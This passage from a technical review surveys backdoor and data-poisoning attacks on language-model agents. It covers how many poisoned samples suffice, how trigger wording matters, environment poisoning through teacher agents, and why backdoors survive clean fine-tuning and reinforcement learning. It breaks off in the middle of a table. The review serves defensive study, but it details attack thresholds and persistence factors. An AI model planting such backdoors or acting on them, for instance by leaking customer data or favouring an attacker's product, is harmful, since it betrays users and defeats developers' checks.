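The backdoored agents still completed purchases, but what they bought matched the requests less well. When the request contained the trigger, the most heavily poisoned agent completed 94% of purchases, compared with 84% for a clean model trained on 50 extra harmless recordings. But the benchmark's score for how well a purchase met the request was 48 for the poisoned agent and 62 for the clean one, so a developer who tracked only completed purchases would miss the damage.

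This experiment comes close to testing virtual prompt injection (VPI) in a tool-using agent. The trigger is an ordinary request, shoppers set it off without knowing, and the model learns to act as if someone had told it to favour a brand. But all the test requests were for sneakers, so the results don't show whether the agent had learned a trigger scenario or just the word "sneakers". The researchers also didn't test whether the effect would survive further training.

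For the thought attack, the researchers used about 4,000 recordings of tool use, of which 80 were translation tasks. Three tools could do the translating, and the researchers varied how many of the 80 recordings used the attacker's choice. As that number rose, the agent favoured the tool more, while completing about as many tasks as before. The poisoned recordings are unusually hard to spot individually because each one shows a real tool doing what the user asked, and only the pattern across many of them is suspicious. An attacker who can read what passes through the tool may need only a single call to benefit.

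### Poisoning the recordings directly

Boisvert and colleagues measured how many poisoned examples an attacker needs if they can supply part of the fine-tuning data. For the tool-use benchmark, τ-Bench, they had a 72-billion-parameter model attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each, with GPT-4o playing the customer, and kept recordings of about 4,000 successful attempts. In the poisoned recordings, they put the trigger in the result of an ordinary tool call and followed it with a call that leaked the customer's data. For the web benchmark, WebArena, they started with 45,000 pairs of a page and the action taken on it. They copied some of the pairs, hid the trigger in each copied page and replaced the action with one that leaked the user's goal.

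On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned samples had no effect and 80 produced an attack success rate (ASR) of about 1%, but 100 produced 97%. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 produced an ASR of 99%. With another model or trigger, such a steep rise could easily occur at a lower or higher number of samples, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The units also differ, since a sample is a whole recorded task on τ-Bench and a single step on WebArena. In either case, one contractor or one modest public dataset could supply enough poisoned samples.

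The next table shows τ-Bench results for four Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, with 200 samples (5% of the data) poisoned.

| Parameters | Attack success rate (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| 7 billion | 99.7 | 35.4 |
| 14 billion | 99.7 | 41.3 |
| 32 billion | 99.7 | 52.3 |

The smallest model was the hardest to backdoor, perhaps because it learns everything in the data less well. In the larger models, the backdoor was as reliable as the test could measure, and performance on the agent's intended task kept improving with size, so choosing the most capable of these models would not protect a developer.

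The wording of the trigger mattered much more than its length. On the web benchmark, the researchers compared readable triggers, worded like the description of a page element, with strings of random-looking identifiers. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 100-token triggers (a token is a word or part of one) had an ASR of 98% if readable and 8% if random. At 500 tokens, the rates were 91% and 0.6%. Raising the poisoning rate to 25% increased the ASR of the random triggers to between 59% and 68%, but the agent with the shorter random trigger completed only 11% of its tasks, down from 22%.

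Boisvert and colleagues think random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. Readable triggers also help the attacker because someone reviewing the data is less likely to notice them. But each readable trigger in these experiments is a fixed piece of text, so the results don't show that an agent would react to the same idea in other words, as a VPI trigger scenario requires.

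An attacker who publishes base models can release weights that already contain the backdoor, without tampering with the recordings. In the same study, such backdoors survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean samples.

### A number of examples or a share of the data?

Researchers have often described poisoning as a share of the data, such as 1%. If an attack needs a fixed share $r$ of $N$ documents, the attacker has to supply $rN$ of them, which becomes impractical when $N$ is in the billions. If it needs a fixed number $k$, the required share $k/N$ shrinks as the dataset grows, and the attack doesn't get harder.

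Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

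The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean data. This is at most part of the explanation, because the researchers found the same pattern when they changed only the amount of data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. These results fit the earlier point that clean data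 without the trigger does little to contradict a backdoor.

The number isn't strictly constant. In another experiment, where the backdoor switched the model's output from English to German, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches. A model updates its weights once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

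Their result also lends some support to one of the two explanations for a finding in the VPI study, where the few poisoned examples that got past the quality filter mostly failed. That explanation is that there were too few of them, whatever their share of the data.

It is less clear how far the finding applies to agents. Boisvert and colleagues see their own thresholds as similar, but they changed the number of poisoned samples without separately changing the amount of clean data, so they can't tell whether a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share of the data. Souly and colleagues didn't test agents, and they leave open whether a more complex behaviour needs more examples. Leaking data is more complex than producing gibberish, because the model has to form a valid tool call with the right contents and then go back to its task. Souly and colleagues also tested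 the 250 documents only up to the end of pretraining, and didn't check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant or an agent.

### Poisoning what the teacher sees

An attacker who can't supply any training data may still be able to influence what a teacher agent records. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The attacker starts with a web page or tool that it controls and adds two things to the ordinary content $o$: a trigger $t$ and an injected instruction $j$. The teacher therefore observes

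$$o^{\dagger} = (o, t, j).$$

If the injection works, the teacher takes the malicious action $a^{\dagger}$. The recording then contains the pair $(o^{\dagger}, a^{\dagger})$, and nothing in it marks the action as a mistake. The developer fine-tunes a student on the recordings, which makes $a^{\dagger}$ more probable whenever the student observes something like $o^{\dagger}$. After release, the attacker needs the student to encounter the trigger again, for instance by visiting the same page or calling the same tool.

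On τ-Bench, the compromised tool looked like a service for logging compliance records, and its output contained an instruction to leak the customer's details. The resulting dataset had 4,000 samples, of which 200 were poisoned. For the web version, which was a harder test, the researchers copied an existing method for collecting data without human help. In this method, many copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each assigned a different personality, explore websites. Another copy reviews each explorer's actions and writes a goal that would explain them. A further copy scores whether the steps make sense for that goal, and the method keeps only the high-scoring recordings.

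Even so, 1,242 poisoned samples got through, out of 54,000. The two checks test whether a recording is coherent, and an extra call in the middle of a sensible task probably doesn't reduce coherence much. Most of the ready-made guardrail models the researchers later tried on the data also missed nearly all of the poisoned web samples.

The students learned their tasks from the same poisoned data. The τ-Bench student's task completion rate rose from 23% to 44%, and the WebArena student's from 0.6% to 16%. The baselines are the students before any fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether clean data would have produced even better agents. But a developer who had only the poisoned dataset would see a large improvement and have no obvious reason to distrust the data.

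### Is this only prompt injection?

Boisvert and colleagues raise this objection themselves, since they tested the students with the same injected text the teacher had seen. But plain prompt injection can't explain the rise in success described in the opening section, from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to about 92% on WebArena, because the text was the same before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on poisoned data therefore changed the students, but the poisoned samples may not account for the whole change. The WebArena student could hardly do anything on the benchmark at first, so some of its early failures to follow the injection may have been due to incompetence. Fine-tuning on clean recordings might have made it better at carrying out all instructions, including injected ones. It might also have made the student stick more closely to its task. Separating these effects would require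 testing a student fine-tuned on clean data with the same text, and the main results don't include that comparison.

It is also unclear whether the students learned a backdoor in the strict sense. In the attack as described, the trigger and the injected instruction are separate pieces of text, but in the experiments the injected text served as the trigger, so someone reading the agent's logs would still find a command. To show that the attack works without the command, the researchers would have to test the student on the harmless-looking part of the text alone. This might well work, since the agents in the direct poisoning experiments learned to react to harmless-looking text with no instruction attached.

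Until someone runs that test, the safest description is that environment poisoning can make an agent much more likely to follow one particular injection. That still helps an attacker, because an injection that would otherwise work one time in six becomes reliable against every copy of the fine-tuned model.

### Triggers in long tasks

A chatbot reads a trigger and answers. An agent may read one early in a task and then take dozens of further steps with it still in view. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, describe this with an update rule,

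$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the text available to the model at step $t$, $p_t$ is its latest plan, $m_t$ is what it has retrieved from memory, and $o_t$ is the latest tool output. Each of these becomes part of the model's next input, so a trigger that enters through a tool can affect a later plan.

Seven existing attacks were run on agents that answered questions, wrote code, shopped online or drove a simulated car. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR, %) for each model family, grouped by the part of the agent where the attack entered.

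| | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44 | 78 | 60 |
| Claude | 10 | 55 | 23 |
| Gemini | 39 | 75 | 49 |
| Qwen | 35 | 55 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 39 | 42 |

The GPT figures in the paper's abstract are average attack success rates, although the abstract calls them rates of "trigger persistence", which sounds like the share of triggers that carried over from one stage to another. Averaging the published results for the two GPT models on questions, code and driving reproduces the figures exactly. An attack can succeed at the very next step, so the figures don't measure how many steps a trigger persisted. They also leave out the shopping task, on which every attack against the one GPT model tested succeeded less than 9% of the time.

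Feng and colleagues ran the attacks by changing an agent's planning, memory or tool component, and left the weights of models such as GPT and Claude alone. Most of the attacks are therefore closer to indirect prompt injection than to backdoors in the sense used here. The results are more useful as evidence about how agents handle poisoned text once it is inside them. Attacks through memory had the highest average in every model family except DeepSeek, which the researchers attribute to agents retrieving the same poisoned text repeatedly.

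They also argue that errors build up when each action changes the situation the agent faces next. One planning attack succeeded at least 92% of the time on the driving task with all five open models, but only 12% to 22% of the time on questions and code. But the target behaviours also differed, and making a car stop suddenly may be easier than making an agent delete a database.

Task accuracy wasn't a reliable sign of an attack. One Qwen model under a memory attack carried out the attacker's command in 88% of coding tasks, while its accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%. The same attack reduced the Kimi K2 model's accuracy more noticeably, from 71% to 56% on questions.

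A backdoor in the weights can also control several steps in a row. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned shopping agents to buy the most expensive item when the agents met a series of triggers in the right order. The first trigger is a rare string in the user's request. The agent's first malicious action leads to a page that contains the next trigger, and so on. If an expected trigger is missing or out of order, the agent goes back a step and behaves normally.

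The attack success rate averaged between 97% and 100% on four text models, and incomplete chains of triggers almost never set off the attack. In practice, the later triggers don't make the backdoor much harder to find by accident, because they follow from the agent's own actions. A tester who happened to use the first trigger would see the agent go wrong. The attacker also has to get a rare string into the user's request and know the shop's pages in advance.

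The short random string that starts the chain was very easy for these models to learn, unlike the long strings in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments. Length may be part of the reason, but Qiu and colleagues' attacker also controls the whole training process and can use any number of poisoned examples.

The backdoor also seemed to improve some of the agents. AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B had both already been trained for this shopping task. AgentLM-7B scored 0.38 before the experiment, 0.56 after fine-tuning on clean data and 0.68 with the backdoor. AgentEvol-7B scored 0.78 after clean fine-tuning and 0.80 with the backdoor. When pages sometimes came back empty, it scored 0.55 after clean fine-tuning and 0.78 with the backdoor. The two general-purpose models did worse with the backdoor than after clean fine-tuning.

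The gains most plausibly come from the part of the poisoned data that teaches an agent to go back when something unexpected happens, which is useful in any shop. Qiu and colleagues didn't train a model on those examples without the malicious ones, so they can't say whether the backdoor itself contributed. A developer comparing test scores would still have preferred the backdoored version of both specialised agents.

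### From experiments to real use

All of these results come from controlled experiments. Boisvert and colleagues used simulated environments and open models, with no live systems or real users' data. Souly and colleagues point out that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. None of the real poisoning incidents on NIST's list (see the opening section) involved a language model agent.

There is better evidence that attackers could access training data. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is more than 1,600 times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in their largest training run. They suggest that an attacker could reach fine-tuning data by infiltrating the outside contractors who often produce it, but say that researchers have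 studied this route less.

Incident reports would be a poor guide to how common such backdoors are. A backdoor causes no incident until an agent encounters the trigger, and in the customer service example, even the customer whose data leaked saw only a completed order.

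## What clean fine-tuning does to a backdoor

A developer who unknowingly downloads a backdoored model will usually fine-tune it before release. Fine-tuning on data with no poisoned examples is called clean fine-tuning. Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so even a large number of good examples doesn't directly correct the malicious response.

The backdoor can still change, because the same weights produce the normal and the triggered behaviour. Any adjustment that improves the model at the developer's tasks also shifts its response to the trigger a little, which can strengthen or weaken the backdoor. Fine-tuning can also affect behaviour that developers want to keep. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can damage a model's safety training.

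### One step of clean training

Zhan and colleagues describe the side effect with a short piece of calculus. They measure the backdoor by a loss,

$$L_{bd}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^{*} \mid x_\delta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_\delta$ is an input that contains the trigger, and $\pi_\theta(a^{*} \mid x_\delta)$ is the probability that the model gives the malicious response $a^{*}$. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give that response and grows as the response becomes less likely. A developer would therefore like this loss to rise.

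The developer's training lowers a different loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the clean examples. Its gradient $G_{cl}$ lists how fast the clean loss rises as each weight increases. One step of training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction,

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{cl},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Let $G_{bd}$ be the gradient of the backdoor loss. When the weights change by a small amount $\Delta$, the backdoor loss changes by about $G_{bd} \cdot \Delta$, the sum of each weight's change times the slope for that weight. Here $\Delta = -\eta\, G_{cl}$, so

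$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, (G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}).$$

Take a model with only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and $G_{bd} = (3, 4)$. Suppose the backdoor loss on one triggered input is 0.50, which means the model gives the malicious response with a probability of about 61%. If $G_{cl} = (1, -2)$, then

$$G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl} = 3 \times 1 + 4 \times (-2) = -5,$$

and the loss rises by 0.05 to 0.55. The probability of the malicious response falls to about 58%. If instead $G_{cl} = (1, 2)$, the product is 11 and the loss falls by 0.11 to 0.39. The probability rises to about 68%, so the developer has reinforced the backdoor with perfectly clean data.

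### Strength and compatibility

The formula has two parts, the loss before the step and the change during it, and Zhan and colleagues define a property of the backdoored model for each. Backdoor strength is

$$S = -\log(L_{bd} + \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A stronger backdoor starts with a lower loss. Gradient compatibility is

$$C = \frac{G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd} \rVert},$$

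where $\lVert G_{bd} \rVert$ is the length of the backdoor gradient. In the example this length is 5, so the compatibility is −1 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. A positive value means that a clean step also lowers the backdoor loss.

Backdoors with the same attack success rate (ASR) can differ in strength. The researchers planted a backdoor in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Before the developer's training, all three had an ASR of 100%, but their strengths were 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0. If the logarithm is natural, a strength of 10.9 corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, so the 7-billion-parameter model was almost certain to issue the malicious command.

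The compatibilities of the three backdoors were −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135, so the formula predicts that the first step of clean fine-tuning would weaken each of them. One plausible reason is that the trigger in this study is a short comment in a line of code, so a triggered input looks almost exactly like an ordinary one. Training on clean examples makes ordinary commands more likely after such text, which leaves less probability for the malicious command. The study didn't test this explanation.

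The paper tested whether a backdoor's strength and compatibility predict its survival by putting many variants of one backdoored model through the same clean fine-tuning. Among variants with a compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors ended with an ASR of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept a higher ASR, with some exceptions.

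These comparisons support both properties as predictors, but the researchers could hold each one only roughly constant while varying the other. They also compared compatibilities only among backdoors with strengths of about 13 and 14.6. Compatibility may matter more or less for ordinary backdoors, whose strengths were well below that, at 9.5 to 10.9. An attacker can deliberately raise both properties, as a later section describes.

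### What a local approximation leaves out

The formula covers one small step, but the developer in this study took 3,000. Both gradients change as the weights move, so a backdoor that weakens at first may later partly recover. The measured ASR fluctuated during fine-tuning instead of falling steadily.

The formula also leaves out the curvature of the loss. A fuller expansion has another term,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, G_{cl}^{\top} H_{bd}\, G_{cl},$$

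where the matrix $H_{bd}$ describes how the slopes of the backdoor loss change from place to place. A very strong backdoor sits near the bottom of a valley, where the slope is almost flat and the ground rises on every side. There the first-order term is tiny and the curvature term can hardly do anything but raise the loss. By this reasoning, which is ordinary calculus and not a result of the study, clean training should tend to wear down a strong backdoor even when its compatibility is zero.

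The analysis also assumes a plain gradient step. Optimisers commonly used for language models rescale the step for each weight, which can reverse the effect on the backdoor. With $G_{bd} = (3, 4)$ and $G_{cl} = (3, -2)$, the dot product is 1, so a plain step reinforces the backdoor slightly. An optimiser that moved both weights by equal amounts would replace $G_{cl}$ with the direction $(1, -1)$. The dot product with $G_{bd}$ would then be −1, so the step would weaken the backdoor.

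Finally, loss and ASR don't always change together. In the ASR test, the model always chose the most likely next token. Fine-tuning can therefore make the malicious command much less probable without changing the ASR, as long as each of the command's tokens remains the most likely choice. A small further change in the probabilities can then make the command disappear from the output.

### A large but incomplete loss in coding agents

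In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the developer fine-tuned each model on 5,000 recordings of solved software tasks, going through the set almost five times. The table shows what happened to the ordinary backdoor, which the researchers tested with the trigger at a random point in a task and again at the first point where it could occur.

| Parameters | ASR before (%) | ASR after, random point (%) | ASR after, first point (%) |
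|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 6 |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in every model. The 7-billion-parameter model kept the most of its backdoor, and it also had the strongest one and the least negative compatibility. That agrees with the theory, but three models of different sizes are too few to confirm it.

The remaining ASR could still be useful to an attacker. An agent with an ASR of 7% that encountered the trigger in ten tasks would have about a 52% chance of producing at least one malicious command, assuming the outcomes were independent.

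Planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model cut the number of test issues it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. After the developer's fine-tuning, it solved only 16. The experiment therefore shows how a backdoor fades in a badly damaged model, and the result might differ if the attacker kept the model's abilities intact.

More clean training reduced the ASR, although the choice of data seems to matter. Another 3,100 updates on the same recordings lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then continued training in two ways from a point near the end of that run. Another 800 updates on the same recordings left the ASR at 16%, while 3,100 updates on 4,871 recordings the model hadn't seen brought it to 2%.

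Based on the formula, the reason may be that a model already trained many times on the same recordings predicts them well, so the clean gradient is small and each step changes the model, including its backdoor, very little. New recordings produce larger gradients. This is an inference, because the new recordings also showed failed attempts at tasks instead of successful ones, and the run that used them was almost four times as long. The researchers also didn't establish that the model still did its work well afterwards.

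The results also varied with how the researchers divided their data. In an earlier version of the experiment, some material overlapped between the sets used for planting the backdoor, testing it and clean training. After clean fine-tuning, the ASR was 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% and 8% in the table. With the trigger at the first possible point, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 51% instead of 2%.

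The planting data and the developer's data had only two complete recordings in common, so shared recordings probably don't explain the result, though the sets may have shared more of the underlying tasks. The planting set was also slightly larger. Whatever the cause, an ASR from one such experiment is only a rough guide to the ASR with another dataset of the same kind.

### Backdoors that hardly weakened

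Boisvert and colleagues got a very different result with agents that use business tools or browse the web. They took heavily poisoned models, like those a malicious supplier might provide, and fine-tuned them on clean data.

For tool use, the poisoned model learned its backdoor on retail tasks. The developer then fine-tuned it for airline tasks, using only 70 airline recordings and between 930 and 4,930 general tool-calling examples. The ASR on airline tasks stayed above 90%, while the agent initially got better at those tasks.

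This result depends partly on the backdoor carrying over from retail to airline tasks. In a separate test before any clean training, a backdoor planted with the same share of poison worked on 98% of airline tasks in the 7-billion-parameter model but only 55% in the 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers report the figure of over 90% for both sizes together. If it holds for the smaller model, clean airline training may have strengthened that backdoor considerably, which the theory allows when compatibility is positive. However, the two tests used different numbers of airline tasks, and nobody measured the compatibility.

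In another run, the developer trained only small adapters instead of all the weights. The attack success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model was 100% after training on either 500 or 1,000 clean examples.

For web browsing, the researchers tested what they considered a strong defence. The developer fine-tuned on the dataset the attacker had poisoned, with every poisoned sample removed. This clean data therefore included pages the attacker had copied, but without the trigger and with the correct action. The ASR remained at 100%.

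This defence may be weaker than it looks. The model had already trained on those clean pages while learning the backdoor, which taught it to act correctly on them and maliciously on the triggered copies. Training on the clean pages again added no new signal to change how it treated the triggered copies. If the model already predicted the right actions well, the clean gradients would also have been small, as in the repeated training of the coding model.

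The earlier *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) also found almost no decline. One of its agents worked in an operating system and downloaded and ran a malicious file when a request contained the trigger. Another shopped online and bought a particular product whenever it appeared in the shop. The researchers planted these backdoors in three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, then trained the models on separate, clean recordings.

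The researchers tried the clean training on the same layers the attacker had changed and, separately, on different layers, since a real developer wouldn't know which ones to choose. In the operating-system agent, the average attack success rate (ASR) went from 98.3% to 100% when the layers matched and to 96.7% when they didn't. In the shopping agent, it went from 94.5% to 94.4% when the layers matched and from 95.4% to 94.4% when they didn't. The lowest ASR for any single model was 90%.

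These changes are too small to interpret. The operating-system results are all multiples of five, so there were probably about 20 test tasks, and a drop from 95% to 90% would be a single task. The test set was a tenth of the recordings and the clean training set was three-tenths, so the developer would have had only about 60 recordings to train on. The same reasoning gives about 110 training recordings for shopping. The experiment is good evidence that a brief clean-up fails, but we can't conclude much from it about a full fine-tuning run.

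### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments. The first row is from Zhan and colleagues, the next two are from Boisvert and colleagues, and the last is from Wang and colleagues. Some training amounts are estimates based on the published settings.

| Agent's work | Poisoned share when planting | Clean training afterwards | Clean data | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 3,000 updates | Same kind of task, with no tasks in common | 7% to 20% |
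| Business tools | 50% | About 60 to 310 updates, with a learning rate 50 times lower than for software | Mostly general tool use | Above 90% |
| Web browsing | 25% | At most about 700 updates, with a learning rate 2.5 to 5 times lower than for software | The original dataset without its poisoned samples | 100% |
| Operating system and shopping | 50% or more | Adapters only, on perhaps 60 to 110 recordings | Same kind of task, with no recordings in common | 90% to 100% |

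The poisoning rate alone can't explain the gap. Half of the planting data was poisoned in both the software and the business-tool experiments, around 2,000 samples in each case, but the outcomes differed widely. The web backdoor survived best despite a lower poisoning rate, though its larger dataset contained more poisoned samples in total.

The amount of clean training is the most likely explanation, at least for business tools. The business-tools developer took about a tenth as many steps as the software developer, or fewer, and each step was much smaller, so the weights may not have moved far enough to disturb the backdoor. This is a realistic case because the agent still improved at its task, and a developer who needs only a light adjustment would have no reason to train for longer.

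This explanation fits the web result less well, because that run was longer and used a higher learning rate than the one for business tools. The familiar data and the trigger could both be part of the reason. The web trigger was a long passage of text, while the software trigger was one short comment. Training on clean inputs may have less effect on how the model responds to a triggered input that looks very different from them, but none of these experiments tests that idea.

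Some of the gap may also come from the difference in scoring mentioned in the opening section. An agent scored on a whole task can have several chances to take the malicious action while the trigger is in view, but an agent scored on a single continuation has only one. This could lower the software ASR, but it probably can't explain a gap as large as 7% versus 100%.

None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so all of these explanations are inferences. A useful experiment would train copies of one backdoored agent for different lengths of time, on both familiar and new data. Without such a test, developers can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning has removed an inherited backdoor, or that survival rates near 100% are typical of long training runs. Model size isn't a safe guide either. Li and colleagues tested several kinds of attack under the same conditions and found that success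 depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with size.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

The backdoors described so far entered during fine-tuning, fairly late in a model's development. A backdoor planted during pretraining may have to survive the rest of pretraining and then the training that turns the model into an assistant.

Souly and colleagues studied the first of these stages. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point, adding poisoned examples to plant the backdoor that switches output from English to German. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier batches.

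The researchers compared only three mixtures, too few to say which kind lasts longest. But one result is relevant to the theory of strength and compatibility. One model's backdoor declined faster at first than another's, yet had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. They concluded that persistence may not be a single quantity. These differences were not visible in the starting ASR, which was nearly 100%, and measuring the first clean step might well have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

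Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied the second stage in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. They counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a much lower bar than a high ASR.

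Three of their four attacks met it. The most durable one made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. After all the clean training, some of the poisoned models still did so on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger they produced gibberish no more often than clean models did.

Another attack made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of this text than a hand-written request did from clean models. The attack also worked better in larger models.

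The third persistent attack is the closest to virtual prompt injection. It trained the model to favour one side in particular comparisons, such as one company's printers over another's, or to give a false answer about which of two rivers is longer. An ordinary question on the subject was enough to trigger this behaviour, without any special string. After clean training, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's choice more than clean models did.

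This is some evidence that a bias tied to a topic can outlast the training that turns a model into a chatbot. It doesn't settle whether such a bias would last in an agent. The researchers measured the bias by checking which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability, and they didn't give the models tools or train them on long tasks.

The gibberish attack also persisted when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. That is about a million tokens, roughly two and a half times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. This makes it more plausible that a few hundred documents could have a lasting effect, but Souly and colleagues call the evidence on this inconclusive, partly because the larger models in the earlier study had relatively little pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter model saw 100 billion tokens, compared with about 140 billion under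 the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

The fourth attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger. After clean training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones. The trigger often made the answers incoherent, but it no longer produced the harmful help the attacker wanted.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only a fraction of a normal pretraining run, may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex pattern. Another possible explanation is that the clean data included safety examples, which taught the models how to respond to harmful requests. Those requests differ from the attacker's inputs only in lacking the trigger, so training on them counteracts the backdoor almost directly. The clean data has nothing that counteracts a trigger for gibberish as directly.

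## Backdoors under reinforcement learning and safety training

Reinforcement learning (RL) grades a model's own attempts, so it can penalise a malicious action only if the action occurs during training and lowers the score. Otherwise, updates may still weaken a backdoor by accident, as they do in clean fine-tuning, but the score does not reward weakening it.

### Why a reward for finishing the task isn't enough

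In both agent experiments below, the developers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely. *The Halt Vector* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, describes each attempt's "advantage" as its score minus the group's average, so a task on which every attempt scores the same has no effect on the weights.

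Suppose that a backdoored agent meets its trigger during training and takes the malicious action in a share $q$ of its attempts. Let $p$ be its chance of completing the task without that action and $p - r$ its chance with it, so that $r$ is the added risk of failure. The average score is then $p - qr$, and the expected advantage of an attempt that includes the malicious action is

$$(p - r) - (p - qr) = -(1-q)\,r.$$

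If the malicious action doesn't interfere with the task, $r$ is zero and so is the expected advantage. For example, a customer service agent that leaks a record and then completes the order receives the full reward. The trigger is usually absent, in which case the malicious action never occurs and can't be scored.

A very reliable backdoor has further protection, because almost every attempt in the group has the same fault and there are few better attempts to compare it with. If an action lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points and the agent takes it in half of its attempts, the action's expected advantage is −0.2, a clear penalty. If the agent takes it in 99.7% of its attempts, the expected advantage is only about −0.001.

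*Gradient Coupling* (2025), a study of RL for agents, includes a lemma with the same implication: the expected advantage of a risky action is negative unless the agent always takes it. The paper also notes that a flawed action can have a positive advantage, and so be reinforced, if it appears more often in successful attempts. Even penalized actions may persist, since some flawed actions in its experiments survived GRPO despite being more common in failed attempts.

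*Suppression hierarchy*, a 2026 technical report on unfinished work, tests what happens when the cue is present in training and the reward counts against the planted behaviour. The researchers taught small models to choose whichever answer to a multiple-choice question a cue pointed to, such as a piece of code that seemed to reveal the grader's answer. The models followed the cue 100% of the time. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, rewarding correct answers on questions that still contained the cue.

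On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this had no effect on any of the three planted behaviours. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the code cue, it cut the behaviour by 82% in one run, 77% in another and not at all in a third, although the runs differed only in their random seed. In the runs that failed, every attempt in a group gave the same wrong answer, so all the advantages were zero. Making the Qwen model's sampling much more random did not help, as none of 30 groups of eight attempts contained a different answer.

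Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers reduced the planted behaviours by 63% to 94% in these two models, because it doesn't depend on the model finding a better answer by chance. But the researchers knew the cue and included it in the clean-up data, which a developer who didn't know the cue couldn't do. The report also covers a 20-billion-parameter model, which is a poor test of removal because it followed the cues 88% to 98% of the time before the researchers planted anything.

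### Two experiments with agents

Boisvert and colleagues used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter tool-use model they had backdoored with 5% poisoned recordings. The 200 retail training tasks did not contain the trigger, and the reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task.

| | Tasks completed (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 35.4 | 99.7 |
| After one pass through the tasks | 44.6 | 99.7 |
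| After two | 45.6 | 99.7 |
| After three | 45.3 | 99.6 |

The agent improved at its task, and the attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which depends on the outcome and so doesn't penalize a poisoned run that can still complete the task. They are probably right, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation, because training included no poisoned runs. It shows only that the backdoor survived training without the trigger. As with clean fine-tuning, the backdoor could also have weakened somewhat without a visible drop in an ASR this close to 100%.

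Zhan and colleagues started RL after supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of the backdoor from their software agents. They ran 150 steps of GRPO on 1,600 clean software tasks, with four attempts at each task. The table gives the ASR for the ordinary backdoor before and after RL. The last two rows are from the earlier version of the experiment, in which some data overlapped between stages.

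| Parameters | Data | Trigger at a random point (%) | Trigger at the first possible point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Separate | 8 → 7 | 0 → 0 |
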